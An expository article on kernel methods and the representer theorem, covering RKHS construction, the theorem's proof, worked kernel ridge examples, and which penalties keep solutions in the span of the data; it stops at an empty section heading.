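# Kernel methods, support vector machines and the representer theorem: what they do and do not establish about learned predictors

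## Kernels, function spaces and regularised learning

Kernel methods are machine-learning techniques that predict the output for a new input by comparing it with examples whose outputs are already known. They make this comparison using a kernel, a function that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how similar they are. The support vector machine, a classifier dating from the early 1990s, is the best-known kernel method. Kernel ridge regression, which predicts quantities instead of classes, is the simplest. By the representer theorem, the predictors that these methods learn are weighted sums of kernel functions, with one function centred on each training example.

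That form describes how a predictor can be written. It does not establish that the predictor is good or that trained neural networks have the same form. We need some vocabulary to discuss both questions.

### The learning problem

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x, such as a description of a house, and returns a number f(x), such as an estimate of its price. A learning algorithm chooses f using a training set of n pairs (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n), each an input with its label. For yes-or-no questions, the labels are +1 and −1, and the sign of f(x) gives the answer. *Learning functions, operators and dynamical systems with kernels* (Rosasco, 2025) describes the standard statistical setting, in which the pairs are independent draws from one unknown distribution and the aim is a small error on future draws.

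A loss ℓ(y, f(x)) puts a number on the error at a single example. The squared loss, (y − f(x))², is the usual choice for predicting quantities. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), and logistic regression uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). They treat the same prediction quite differently, as these values for an example with label +1 show:

| Prediction f(x) | Squared | Hinge | Logistic |
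|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong sign) | 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 (right, but weakly) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 3 (right, strongly) | 4 | 0 | 0.05 |

When the label y is 1, the squared loss is the same for a prediction of 3 as for a prediction of −1, although 3 has the correct sign. The hinge loss is zero once y·f(x) reaches 1, while the logistic loss keeps shrinking as y·f(x) grows but never reaches zero.

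A small loss on the training set is not enough by itself. A function that equals y_i at each training input and zero everywhere else has no training loss at all (provided no input appears twice with different labels), and it is useless on new inputs. Regularised learning deals with this by limiting the search to some space of functions H and adding a penalty for the size of the function:

minimise over f in H:  Σ_i ℓ(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ‖f‖²

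Here ‖f‖ is the norm of f, its size as measured in the space H, and the regularisation strength λ > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. Statisticians call the average training loss the empirical risk, and the whole procedure regularised empirical risk minimisation.

The formula above sums the losses, a convention kept from here on. Other authors scale the terms differently, which changes the meaning of λ but not the method. Rosasco averages the losses, so a regularisation strength of 0.001 there, with 1,000 training examples, corresponds to λ = 1. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, multiply the losses by 1/λ and leave the penalty unweighted, which gives the same minimiser. Software for support vector machines often multiplies the losses by a constant C and the penalty by ½, so C = 1/(2λ) and a large C means weak regularisation. The documentation for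 *sklearn.kernel_ridge.KernelRidge* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives the same conversion between its regularisation strength and C.

### Kernels and the Gram matrix

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x') that satisfies one further condition. Take any finite set of inputs x_1, …, x_n and put the value k(x_i, x_j) in row i, column j of an n-by-n matrix K. This is the Gram matrix. It has to be positive semidefinite, which means that

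Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) ≥ 0

for every choice of real numbers c_1, …, c_n. The terminology varies. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, call such kernels "positive definite", and add the word "strictly" when the sum is zero only if every c_i is zero.

Many plausible similarity scores fail the test. Suppose a score gives each of two objects a similarity of 1 to itself and 2 to the other. With c = (1, −1) the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 = −2, so the score is not a kernel. The condition matters because the sum is a squared length, as shown below, and squared lengths cannot be negative.

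A kernel can be defined on inputs that are not vectors. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) mentions kernels for strings, trees, graphs, molecular fingerprints and probability distributions.

### From a kernel to a space of functions

Fixing one argument of a kernel k at x gives a function of the other argument, written k(·, x), whose value at x' is k(x', x). Every kernel generates a space H from these functions, and Kanagawa and colleagues give the full construction.

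Start with all finite weighted sums f = Σ_i a_i k(·, x_i). The points x_i can be any inputs, whether or not they are in a training set, and the weights can be negative. Given a second sum g = Σ_j b_j k(·, z_j), define the inner product of the two as

⟨f, g⟩ = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j k(x_i, z_j).

One function may have several expansions with different weights, but the double sum is the same whichever is used. It equals Σ_j b_j f(z_j), which depends on f only through its values, and the same argument works for g. Setting g = f gives the squared norm, ‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j), which is nonnegative by the condition on the Gram matrix.

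Now let g be the single function k(·, x). The double sum collapses to Σ_i a_i k(x_i, x), which is just f(x). Hence

f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩.

The reproducing property is that the value of a function f at x equals the inner product of f with k(·, x). In particular, the inner product of k(·, x) with k(·, x') is k(x, x'), so the norm of k(·, x) is √k(x, x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of an inner product is at most the product of the two norms, so |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·√k(x, x). A function of norm zero is therefore zero everywhere, which is the last property needed to show that ⟨f, g⟩ is an inner product.

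The remaining step is to complete the space by adding the limits of sequences of finite sums, since these limits may not be finite sums themselves. If the functions f_1, f_2, … in such a sequence come arbitrarily close to one another in norm, applying the last inequality to f_n − f_m shows that their values at any given x do too. The values therefore converge to a number f(x) at each x, which defines the limiting function f. The norm of f is the limit of the norms of the f_n, and Kanagawa and colleagues verify that any other such sequence with the same limit gives the same norm.

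The completed space is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k. The Moore–Aronszajn theorem shows that each kernel has exactly one RKHS, so choosing a kernel also determines the set of candidate functions and the norm in the penalty.

Some familiar function spaces lack the reproducing property. Rosasco gives the example of the space of square-integrable functions, with the integral of f² as the squared norm. Changing a function at one point does not change the integral, so the norm does not constrain the function's value there. A learning problem needs a norm that does, because the loss depends on f only through its values at n points.

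### What the norm measures

The reproducing property also ties the norm to how fast a function can vary. Subtracting two evaluations gives f(x) − f(x') = ⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x')⟩, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k(·, x) − k(·, x')‖.

*Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) proves this bound and describes it as folklore. The second factor does not depend on f. Expanding its square shows that it equals √(k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x')), a kind of distance between the two inputs. A function with a small norm must therefore give nearly equal outputs at inputs that are close in this distance.

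Distance under a kernel can differ greatly from ordinary distance. In *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirm the well-known result that for the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ²‖x − x'‖²/2), the kernel distance is at most γ times the ordinary distance, so no function f in the space is steeper than γ‖f‖. They also show that no such constant exists for the kernel min(x, x') on the interval from 0 to 1. Its kernel distance is √|x − x'|, so two inputs 0.0001 apart are 0.01 apart under the kernel. Some function of norm 1 changes by the full 0.01 between them, an average slope of 100, and the slope can be higher still between closer points.

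The kernel determines how much smoothness a small norm implies. Kanagawa and colleagues illustrate this with the Matérn kernels, a family with an adjustable smoothness parameter. When that parameter plus half the input dimension is a whole number s, the squared RKHS norm is within constant factors of the sum of the squared L² norms of the function and its derivatives up to order s. The Gaussian kernel is the limit of the family as the parameter goes to infinity, and every function in its RKHS is infinitely differentiable. The norm also depends on the function's magnitude, since doubling f doubles ‖f‖ however smooth f is.

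### Feature maps and the kernel trick

Kernels are often introduced through feature maps. A feature map Φ sends each input to a vector in an inner product space, possibly of infinite dimension. Any feature map yields a kernel through k(x, x') = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x')⟩, because the sum in the Gram-matrix condition is then the squared length of Σ_i c_i Φ(x_i), which is never negative. Conversely, every kernel has at least one feature map, namely x ↦ k(·, x).

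The linear kernel k(x, x') = x·x' is the plainest case. Its features are the input coordinates themselves, its RKHS consists of the functions f(x) = w·x, and ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector w. The polynomial kernel (x·x')^p is more interesting. With two coordinates and p = 2,

(x_1x'_1 + x_2x'_2)² = x_1²x'_1² + 2x_1x_2x'_1x'_2 + x_2²x'_2²,

which is the inner product of the vectors (x_1², √2·x_1x_2, x_2²) for the two inputs. The four-entry vector (x_1², x_1x_2, x_2x_1, x_2²) gives the same kernel, so the feature map is not unique. Adding a positive constant before taking the power, as in (x·x' + c)^p, brings in the lower-degree products as well.

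In general, the features of the kernel (x·x')^p are all products of p coordinates. With 100 coordinates and p = 5, there are ten billion of them, counting different orders separately, but computing the kernel takes only about a hundred multiplications and a fifth power. The purpose of the kernel trick is to make this saving. If an algorithm uses its inputs only through inner products, we can replace each inner product with a kernel value and never compute the features.

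Hofmann and colleagues demonstrate the kernel trick on a simple classifier that assigns a new input to whichever class has the nearer mean in feature space. Multiplying out the squared distances leaves only kernel values. The classifier compares the average kernel value between the new input and the positive examples with the average for the negative examples, and adds a constant. The boundary between the classes is flat in feature space but can be curved in the original input space.

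The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖²/(2σ²)), needs the kernel trick because its feature space has infinitely many dimensions. Hofmann and colleagues prove that it is a kernel by expanding exp(x·x'/σ²) as a power series, which is a sum of polynomial kernels with positive weights, and then rescaling. The Gaussian kernel is also strictly positive definite, so its Gram matrix on distinct inputs is always invertible.

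### Why theorists study kernel predictors

Kernel predictors are unusually easy to analyse mathematically. If the loss is continuous and convex in the prediction, as all three losses above are, then for any λ > 0 the training problem is convex and has exactly one minimiser, as Rosasco notes. For the squared loss, the solution has an explicit formula, since the coefficients α_i of the kernel functions k(·, x_i) solve the linear system (K + λI)α = y, where I is the identity matrix and y the list of labels. Training a neural network is generally not a convex problem, and its solution has no comparable formula. Pedro Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) contrasts the well-developed theory of kernel machines with the poor understanding of deep learning, but notes that deep networks generally perform better in practice.

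### A two-point example

A training set of two examples is small enough to work through by hand, and later calculations will come back to it. The inputs are the numbers 0 and 1, and their labels are 2 and 0. The kernel is k(x, x') = 2^(−(x − x')²), a Gaussian kernel written with base 2 to keep the arithmetic clean. (In the form exp(−γ²(x − x')²/2), it has γ = √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18.) Each input has kernel value 1 with itself and ½ with the other, so the Gram matrix is

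K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]].

Multiplying K by (1, 1) gives (1.5, 1.5), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5). K scales both vectors without turning them, so they are its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The direction (1, 1) represents what the two outputs have in common, and (1, −1) represents the difference between them. The labels (2, 0) are the sum of these two vectors, so they contain equal amounts of both.

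The penalty differs between the two directions. A kernel expansion f = α_1k(·, 0) + α_2k(·, 1) has the values Kα at the two inputs and the squared norm α·Kα. The function that outputs 1 at both inputs has coefficients (2/3, 2/3) and squared norm 4/3. The function that outputs 1 at the first input and −1 at the second has coefficients (2, −2) and squared norm 4, three times as large. The bound on variation holds with equality for this second function, because the kernel distance between the inputs is √(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, the norm is 2, and the output changes by 2.

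## What the representer theorem states and how it is proved

In the two-point example, we computed the norms of kernel expansions on the training inputs 0 and 1. The RKHS H of the same kernel contains infinitely many other functions, including k(·, 2), k(·, 0.3) − 5k(·, 17) and the limits of such sums. By the representer theorem, we can minimise the regularised loss over all of H by searching only the span of the data, which is the set of all weighted sums of the n functions k(·, x_i).

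### Origins in spline smoothing

The result grew out of work on smoothing splines, a way of drawing smooth curves through noisy measurements. A smoothing spline of order m minimises

Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ ∫ (f^(m)(x))² dx

over the functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose m-th derivative f^(m) is square-integrable. The mathematician Isaac Schoenberg had shown years earlier that the solution is a piecewise polynomial of degree 2m − 1. A geometric account of the related interpolation problem came from de Boor and Lynch (1966), in *On splines and their minimum properties*, who identified spline interpolation with orthogonal projection in a Hilbert space.

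Around 1970, the statisticians George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba saw that the functions in the smoothing problem form an RKHS, and that a short geometric argument gives the form of the solution. They published the result in *Some results on Tchebycheffian spline functions and stochastic processes* (1971). Schölkopf and colleagues credit that paper with the theorem for the squared loss, or for hard constraints on the predictions, with λ‖f‖² as the penalty. In *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment* (2013), Wahba recalls that one of the two, probably Kimeldorf, thought the result too trivial to submit. The journal accepted the paper within three weeks.

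Vladimir Vapnik and coworkers later arrived at the support vector machine by a different argument. At a 1996 conference, Wahba spoke about representers just before Vapnik presented the SVM and the kernel trick, and someone in the audience called out, "That looks like Grace Wahba's stuff." The SVM solves the same type of problem, with the hinge loss in place of the squared loss.

### The general statement

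The version that most machine-learning texts now use is the one that Schölkopf and colleagues proved in 2001. Let k be a kernel on any nonempty set of inputs, with RKHS H, and let x_1, …, x_n be the training points. Let c be any function of the n predictions, with values that are real numbers or +∞, and let g be any strictly increasing function on [0, ∞). Then every f in H that attains a finite minimum of

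c(f(x_1), …, f(x_n)) + g(‖f‖)

has the form f = Σ_i α_i k(·, x_i) for some real numbers α_1, …, α_n.

The function c can depend on the labels in any way. Choosing c = Σ_i ℓ(y_i, f(x_i)) and g(t) = λt² gives the regularised learning problem of the previous section. But c can also combine the predictions at different points in ways other than a sum, which Cox and O'Sullivan's earlier extension to non-quadratic losses, from 1990, did not allow. Letting c take the value +∞ allows hard constraints. If c is 0 when f(x_i) = y_i for every i and +∞ otherwise, the problem is to find the function with the smallest norm that fits the labels exactly. Schölkopf and colleagues also cover kernel principal component analysis, which looks for informative features of unlabelled data, by setting c to 0 if the outputs on the training set have variance 1 and to +∞ otherwise.

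### The proof

Take any function f in H. Because the span of the data has finite dimension, f has an orthogonal projection onto it. Call the projection f_S and the remainder v, so that

f = f_S + v, with f_S = Σ_i α_i k(·, x_i) and ⟨v, k(·, x_j)⟩ = 0 for every j.

The inner product ⟨v, k(·, x_j)⟩ equals v(x_j) by the reproducing property. The remainder v is therefore zero at every training point, so f and f_S make the same n predictions there. Since c depends on the function only through these predictions, it has the same value for f and f_S.

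The norms are different. As v is orthogonal to f_S, Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖f‖² = ‖f_S‖² + ‖v‖².

If v is not zero, f_S has a strictly smaller norm than f, and g(‖f_S‖) is strictly less than g(‖f‖). Replacing f with f_S leaves the first term of the objective unchanged and lowers the second, so f was not a minimiser. Every minimiser therefore has v = 0 and lies in the span of the data.

In the two-point example, with kernel k(x, x') = 2^(−(x − x')²), the function k(·, 2) is not in the span of k(·, 0) and k(·, 1), but we can project it onto that span. Its values at the training inputs 0 and 1 are 1/16 and 1/2. Solving Kα = (1/16, 1/2) gives α = (−1/4, 5/8), so the projection is −¼k(·, 0) + ⅝k(·, 1). The two functions agree at 0 and 1 and differ elsewhere. At the input 2, the original equals 1 and the projection about 0.30. The squared norm falls from 1 to 19/64, also about 0.30. Any loss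 that depends only on the predictions at 0 and 1 is the same for both functions, so adding a penalty that increases with the norm makes the objective lower for the projection.

### Solving for the coefficients

We can now substitute f = Σ_i α_i k(·, x_i) into the objective. The predictions at the training points are the entries of the vector Kα, and the squared norm is α·Kα. The search over H becomes a search over n numbers:

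minimise over α:  c((Kα)_1, …, (Kα)_n) + g(√(α·Kα)).

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes this step as a kind of dimensionality reduction for optimisation.

With the squared loss and the penalty λ‖f‖², the objective is |y − Kα|² + λα·Kα, where the bars denote the ordinary length of a vector. Its gradient is zero when

K((K + λI)α − y) = 0,

and α = (K + λI)⁻¹y solves this equation. The inverse exists for every λ > 0, because the eigenvalues of K are never negative and adding λI raises each of them by λ. This is the kernel ridge solution. Heckman (2011), in *The theory and application of penalized methods*, reaches the same formula from a Bayesian starting point. Suppose that the unknown function is a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance k, and that each label adds independent normal noise with variance σ². The posterior mean of the function is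 then the kernel ridge solution with λ = σ².

For the two-point example, with labels (2, 0), take λ = 0.5. Then

K + λI = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]] and (K + λI)⁻¹ = [[0.75, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.75]],

so α = (1.5, −0.5). The learned predictor is f(x) = 1.5·k(x, 0) − 0.5·k(x, 1), and its fitted values Kα are 1.25 and 0.25. At a new input halfway between the two, both kernel values are about 0.84, and so is the prediction.

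The fit misses both labels because a closer fit would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the loss. Its squared errors add up to 0.625 and its squared norm is 1.75, so the objective is 0.625 + 0.5 × 1.75 = 1.5. Fitting the labels exactly requires the coefficients (8/3, −4/3), whose squared norm of 16/3 makes the objective about 2.67. The zero function has no penalty but a loss of 4, so its objective is 4.

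Rearranging (K + λI)α = y shows that each coefficient is the error at its own training point divided by λ. Here the errors 0.75 and −0.25, divided by 0.5, give 1.5 and −0.5. The representer theorem states only that some coefficients exist, not how they relate to the errors. *Some Properties of Regularized Kernel Methods* (De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues, 2004) proves what it calls a quantitative version for convex losses. When the objective sums the losses and adds λ‖f‖², the result is α_i = −ℓ'(y_i, f(x_i))/(2λ), where ℓ' is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. At a kink, such as the corner of the hinge loss, some slope between those on either side replaces ℓ'.

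### Nonconvex losses and weaker penalties

The proof does not assume that the loss is convex. Schölkopf and colleagues note that one could therefore minimise an upper bound on the test error directly, even if the bound is an awkward function of ‖f‖. But they point out that without convexity the problem in α can have several local minima, and an algorithm will typically find only one.

Reducing the problem to n coefficients does not help with this, because the finite problem has the same local minimisers as the original. A local minimiser in H must lie in the span of the data. If it did not, shrinking its orthogonal part v slightly would leave the loss unchanged and lower the penalty. Conversely, a local minimiser within the span is also one in H, since adding a small orthogonal part can only raise the penalty.

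*Kernel-based identification of nonlinear port-Hamiltonian systems* (2026) proves a representer theorem for learning port-Hamiltonian systems from data. These systems are models of physical devices built around an energy function. The theorem reduces the learning problem to a finite one, but it remains nonconvex. The paper tests an algorithm for this problem on 16 data points from a simulated electrical circuit. The learned model fitted the data fairly closely, with a misfit of about 0.0042, but its output on a new input signal was far from the true one. The paper attributes this to the nonconvexity and an overly flexible class of models, and concludes that the algorithm probably stopped at a poor local minimum. Building in known facts about the circuit's wiring reduced the misfit to about 0.0000029, and the predicted output then followed the true one closely.

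The conclusion is weaker if g is nondecreasing but flat in places. Replacing f with f_S still cannot raise the objective, so the projection of any minimiser is also a minimiser, but other minimisers may lie outside the span. In the two-point example, let the penalty be zero for norms up to 3 and increase beyond that. The exact fit in the span has norm √(16/3), or about 2.31, and an objective of zero. Adding the remainder that k(·, 2) left after projection, whose squared norm is 45/64, changes neither training prediction and raises the norm to only about 2.46. The new function also has an objective of zero but is not a kernel expansion on the training points. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2013), in *Characterizing the Representer Theorem*, state both versions, with "some minimizer" for increasing penalties and "all minimizers" for strictly increasing ones, and show that penalties which increase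 with the norm are essentially the only ones for which the theorem holds.

### Existence and uniqueness

The theorem describes minimisers but does not guarantee that any exist. Some statements of it make this explicit. *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (2026), which gives a version for functions with several outputs, begins the theorem's conclusion with "If a minimizer of (18) exists". Yu and colleagues treat their version as vacuously true when no minimiser exists.

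Logistic regression without a penalty is the standard example of a problem with no minimiser. Suppose some function in H has the correct sign at every training point. Each time the function is doubled, the logistic loss falls at every point, and the total approaches zero without reaching it. Adding a penalty of λ‖f‖² with λ > 0 guarantees a minimiser here, because the penalty eventually rises by more than the loss falls. The penalty does not guarantee a minimiser for every loss the theorem allows, since a loss such as −f(x_1)⁴ falls faster than the penalty rises.

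Heckman notes that we can determine whether a minimiser exists by studying the finite-dimensional problem. If the loss is continuous and bounded below and the penalty is λ‖f‖² with λ > 0, the objective grows without limit as the norm of f increases within the span, so it has a minimum there. Projecting a function onto the span never raises the objective, so this is also the minimum over H. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) uses one theorem for the existence of a solution and the representer theorem for its form.

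Uniqueness also needs a separate argument. As noted earlier, a convex loss with the penalty λ‖f‖² has exactly one minimising function, but the coefficients of that function need not be unique. If K is singular, there is a nonzero vector d with Kd = 0. The function Σ_i d_i k(·, x_i) then has squared norm d·Kd = 0, so it is zero everywhere, and adding d to α leaves the predictor unchanged. For example, take the linear kernel k(x, x') = xx' with training inputs 1 and 2. The functions k(·, 1) and k(·, 2) are x and 2x, so the coefficients (2, 0) and (0, 1) both give the predictor f(x) = 2x. When K is singular, the formula (K + λI)⁻¹y gives one of infinitely many possible sets of coefficients. With the Gaussian kernel, the coefficients are unique as long as the training inputs are distinct.

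When K is singular, different coefficient vectors give the same predictor, so a large α_i may reflect which vector the solver returned rather than a property of the predictor.

### Offsets and reference functions

Support vector machines usually add a constant b to the predictor and leave it out of the penalty, so that moving every prediction up or down costs nothing. The basic theorem does not cover this. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore state a semiparametric version, which allows any combination of M fixed functions ψ_1, …, ψ_M to enter without a penalty. The solution becomes

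Σ_i α_i k(·, x_i) + Σ_p β_p ψ_p.

The earlier proof still applies to the penalised part f, because for any fixed choice of the unpenalised part, the loss depends on f only through its values at the training points. Schölkopf and colleagues also require that only the zero combination of the ψ_p vanishes at every training point, which makes the β_p unique. The spline result already had this form, since the penalty on the m-th derivative is zero for polynomials of degree below m, and these appear in the solution as extra terms.

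De Vito and colleagues show that including a constant offset also requires the other coefficients to sum to zero. With the squared loss, the equations for the two-point example become (K + λI)α + b(1, 1) = y and α_1 + α_2 = 0. At λ = 0.5 the solution is α = (1, −1) and b = 1, with fitted values 1.5 and 0.5. The objective drops from 1.5 to 1 because the average of the labels no longer adds to the penalty. Predictions far from both training inputs now approach 1 instead of 0.

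The offset b makes existence and uniqueness harder to guarantee. De Vito and colleagues prove that a solution exists for classification if the training set contains both labels. If every label were +1, raising b would keep lowering the logistic loss without increasing the penalty, so no minimum would exist. The hinge loss would still have a solution, but not a unique one, since f = 0 with any b of at least 1 gives an objective of zero. For the hinge loss in general, they give a uniqueness condition that depends on the number of support vectors (training points with nonzero coefficients) in each class.

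A related change is to penalise the distance from a reference function f_0 in H, for example a predictor learned from an older data set. If f = f_0 + h, the penalty is λ‖h‖², and the loss depends on h only through its values at the training points, so the theorem applies to h. The solution is f_0 plus a kernel expansion. For the squared loss, the coefficients are (K + λI)⁻¹ times the vector of f_0's errors on the new labels, y_i − f_0(x_i). Schölkopf and colleagues call this biased regularisation.

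### Losses that use other information about the function

Some losses depend on more than the values f(x_1), …, f(x_n). A method might also use unlabelled inputs, for instance by penalising differences between predictions at neighbouring points. The expansion then has to include a kernel function for each unlabelled input that enters the loss, because the remainder v in the proof is guaranteed to be zero only at points whose kernel functions are in the span.

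The proof also works when the loss depends on f through n measurements L_1, …, L_n that are linear and continuous in the RKHS norm. Each measurement L_i has a representer, a function η_i in H with L_i(f) = ⟨f, η_i⟩ for every f in H, and these representers replace the functions k(·, x_i) in the proof. Wahba recalls that the original argument covered such measurements.

Heckman describes an application in studies of the HIV epidemic. Researchers wanted to estimate the infection rate at each past date, but their data were counts of new AIDS diagnoses. The expected number of diagnoses up to a given date is the integral, over all earlier dates, of the infection rate times the probability that someone infected then has developed AIDS by the given date. Applying the same integral to the kernel gives the representer. One of the studies penalised the squared second derivative of the rate, so its solution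 also contains an unpenalised straight line.

Not every kernel gives derivatives a representer. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ²(x − x')²/2), the slope of f at x_i has the representer γ²(x − x_i)k(x, x_i), which is negative to the left of x_i and positive to the right. A loss that uses measured slopes adds one such function per measurement to the minimiser's expansion. Zhou, in *Derivative reproducing properties for kernel methods in learning theory*, proves a representer theorem for data on values and gradients when the kernel is smooth enough. El-Boukkouri, Garnier and Roustant (2025), in *General reproducing properties in RKHS with application to derivative and integral operators*, weaken the requirement for functions of one variable: it is enough that k is continuously differentiable and that its mixed derivative, taken once in each argument, exists and is continuous near the points where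 x = x'. The kernel min(x, x') does not meet this condition. Functions of norm 1 in its RKHS can be arbitrarily steep, so the slope at a point has no representer, and the theorem does not apply to a loss that uses it.

### Guarantees and their conditions

In this table, "the data" means the values of f at the n training points, and λ is positive.

| Problem | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Any loss on the data, strictly increasing penalty | Every minimiser is a kernel expansion on the training points |
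| Any loss on the data, nondecreasing penalty | If a minimiser exists, at least one is such an expansion |
| Continuous loss bounded below, penalty λ‖f‖² | A minimiser exists |
| Continuous convex loss, penalty λ‖f‖² | Exactly one function minimises the objective; its coefficients are unique if K is invertible |
| Squared loss, penalty λ‖f‖² | The coefficients (K + λI)⁻¹y give the minimiser |
| Unpenalised functions ψ_p added to f | Any minimiser is a kernel expansion plus a combination of the ψ_p |
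| Penalty λ‖f − f_0‖² | Any minimiser is f_0 plus a kernel expansion |
| Loss on other continuous linear measurements, strictly increasing penalty | Every minimiser is a weighted sum of their representers |

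## Which penalties and training procedures keep the solution in the span of the data

The representer theorem holds on every data set if the penalty increases with the RKHS norm. It may not hold for a different penalty, such as one designed to favour predictors that use few features.

Let Ω(f) be any penalty on H. Whether the representer theorem holds for Ω is easiest to study for interpolation, where we minimise Ω(f) subject to f(x_i) = y_i for every i, because no loss function is involved. Argyriou, Micchelli and Pontil (2009), in *When is there a representer theorem?*, explain why a positive result for interpolation carries over to regularised problems, assuming that minimisers exist. Suppose g minimises the regularised problem. If the theorem holds for interpolation, then among the functions that make the same n predictions as g, one with the smallest penalty lies in the span of the data.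 It has the same loss as g and no larger a penalty, so it also minimises the regularised problem. The converse needs mild conditions, which the squared, hinge and logistic losses satisfy but a constant loss does not.

### The orthogonality test

Argyriou and colleagues prove that the theorem holds for Ω on every data set exactly when

Ω(f + p) ≥ Ω(f) whenever ⟨f, p⟩ = 0.

"Every data set" here includes data from any continuous linear measurements of f, as well as values at points.

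If Ω passes the test, the earlier projection argument still works. Projecting a solution onto the span doesn't change how well it fits the data and doesn't increase its penalty, so the projection is also a solution.

For the other direction, suppose that the theorem holds on every data set. Let f be any nonzero function and p any function orthogonal to it. By the theorem, some multiple of f minimises Ω(h) subject to the single constraint ⟨h, f⟩ = ‖f‖², and f is the only multiple that satisfies this constraint. Since ⟨p, f⟩ = 0, f + p also satisfies it, so Ω(f + p) ≥ Ω(f). If f = 0, every h satisfies the constraint and the span contains only the zero function, which must then be a minimiser.

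### From the test to the norm

The test compares only functions that differ by an orthogonal step, but we can chain such steps. In the plane, adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) gives (1, 1), and adding (1, −1), which is orthogonal to (1, 1), gives (2, 0). Neither step can lower the penalty, so Ω(2, 0) ≥ Ω(1, 0). If the first step is (0, t) instead, a second orthogonal step can reach (1 + t², 0), which covers every factor above 1. The same construction works in any direction, so Ω never decreases as we move outward along a ray from the origin.

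Orthogonal steps can also turn a vector. Turning through an angle θ in m equal steps, each at right angles to the current vector, multiplies its length by 1/cos(θ/m)^m. For a right angle, two steps double the length, ten steps add 13%, and a hundred steps add 1.2%. With enough steps we can therefore turn f to point in any direction while barely lengthening it, and then move outwards along the new ray. It follows that

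if ‖g‖ > ‖f‖, then Ω(g) ≥ Ω(f).

Yu and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient when H has at least two dimensions. Sufficiency is easy to prove because f + p has a larger norm than f whenever p is nonzero and orthogonal to f.

Earlier versions of the result assumed more about Ω. Argyriou and colleagues required it to be differentiable. The test then forces the gradient of Ω at f to point along f, so Ω stays constant as f moves around a sphere. *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces* (Dinuzzo and Schölkopf, 2012) assumed only lower semicontinuity, meaning that the penalty of a limit is never above the limit of the penalties. It also used the argument of turning by small steps. Under either assumption, Ω must be a nondecreasing function of the norm.

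Yu and colleagues removed the continuity assumption, which allows some penalties that are not functions of the norm alone. For example, let Ω be 0 on the unit ball, except at one boundary point where it is 1, and +∞ outside the ball. This penalty passes the test, although it takes two different values at norm 1. Such exceptions can occur at only countably many values of the norm.

Yu and colleagues show that if multiplying f by any positive number multiplies the penalty Ω(f) by the same number, as it does for every norm, then Ω passes the test only if it is a constant multiple of the Hilbert norm.

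### How the ℓ1 penalty fails

The ℓ1 norm of a weight vector w is |w_1| + … + |w_d|. It is a popular penalty because it tends to make many weights exactly zero. Take the linear predictor f(x) = w·x and a single training example, x = (2, 1) with label 2. The interpolation problem is

minimise |w_1| + |w_2| subject to 2w_1 + w_2 = 2.

A unit of w_1 adds 2 to the prediction and a unit of w_2 adds 1, but both add the same amount to the penalty. The solution with the smallest penalty is therefore (1, 0), which has norm 1. This solution is outside the span of the data, which consists of the multiples of (2, 1).

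The only multiple of (2, 1) that fits the label is (0.8, 0.4), the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Its ℓ1 norm is 1.2. Adding p = (0.2, −0.4), which is orthogonal to (2, 1), gives (1, 0) and lowers the ℓ1 norm to 1, so the ℓ1 penalty fails the test. Both solutions fit the training example, but at the input (0, 1) the ℓ1 solution predicts 0 and the Euclidean one predicts 0.4.

Changing the kernel can repair some failures. The penalty 4w_1² + w_2² gives the solution (0.5, 1), which is also outside the span. But this penalty is the squared norm for a different inner product, whose kernel is k(x, x') = x_1x'_1/4 + x_2x'_2, and the solution is k(·, (2, 1)). Changing the kernel cannot repair the failure for the ℓ1 norm, which does not come from any inner product.

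*A Generalized Representer Theorem for Hilbert Space* (Diwale and Jones, 2018) covers ℓ1 penalties by replacing the span with a larger subspace. In this example, the only subspace containing both (2, 1) and (1, 0) is the whole plane, so the theorem no longer makes the problem smaller.

If a penalty fails the test, the theorem fails on at least one data set, but not on all. For example, if the training inputs span the whole space, every w is in their span whatever the penalty. Argyriou and colleagues also note that with the hinge or logistic loss and linearly independent inputs, the theorem still holds when the penalty is a function of the norm that decreases in places, as long as the penalty is lower semicontinuous and the norm is bounded wherever the penalty is.

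When we learn several linear predictors together, a weaker form of the theorem is often enough, in which each task's weights are a combination of the training inputs from all the tasks. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the tasks' weight vectors. Argyriou and colleagues show that some solution has this form when the penalty is the trace norm, the sum of W's singular values, which favours tasks with shared structure. The test for a penalty Ω is whether Ω(W + P) ≥ Ω(W) whenever every column of P is orthogonal to every column of W. Penalising the sum of squared entries of W instead makes each task's weights a combination of its own inputs only, so one task's data has no effect on another's weights.

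### Spaces without an inner product

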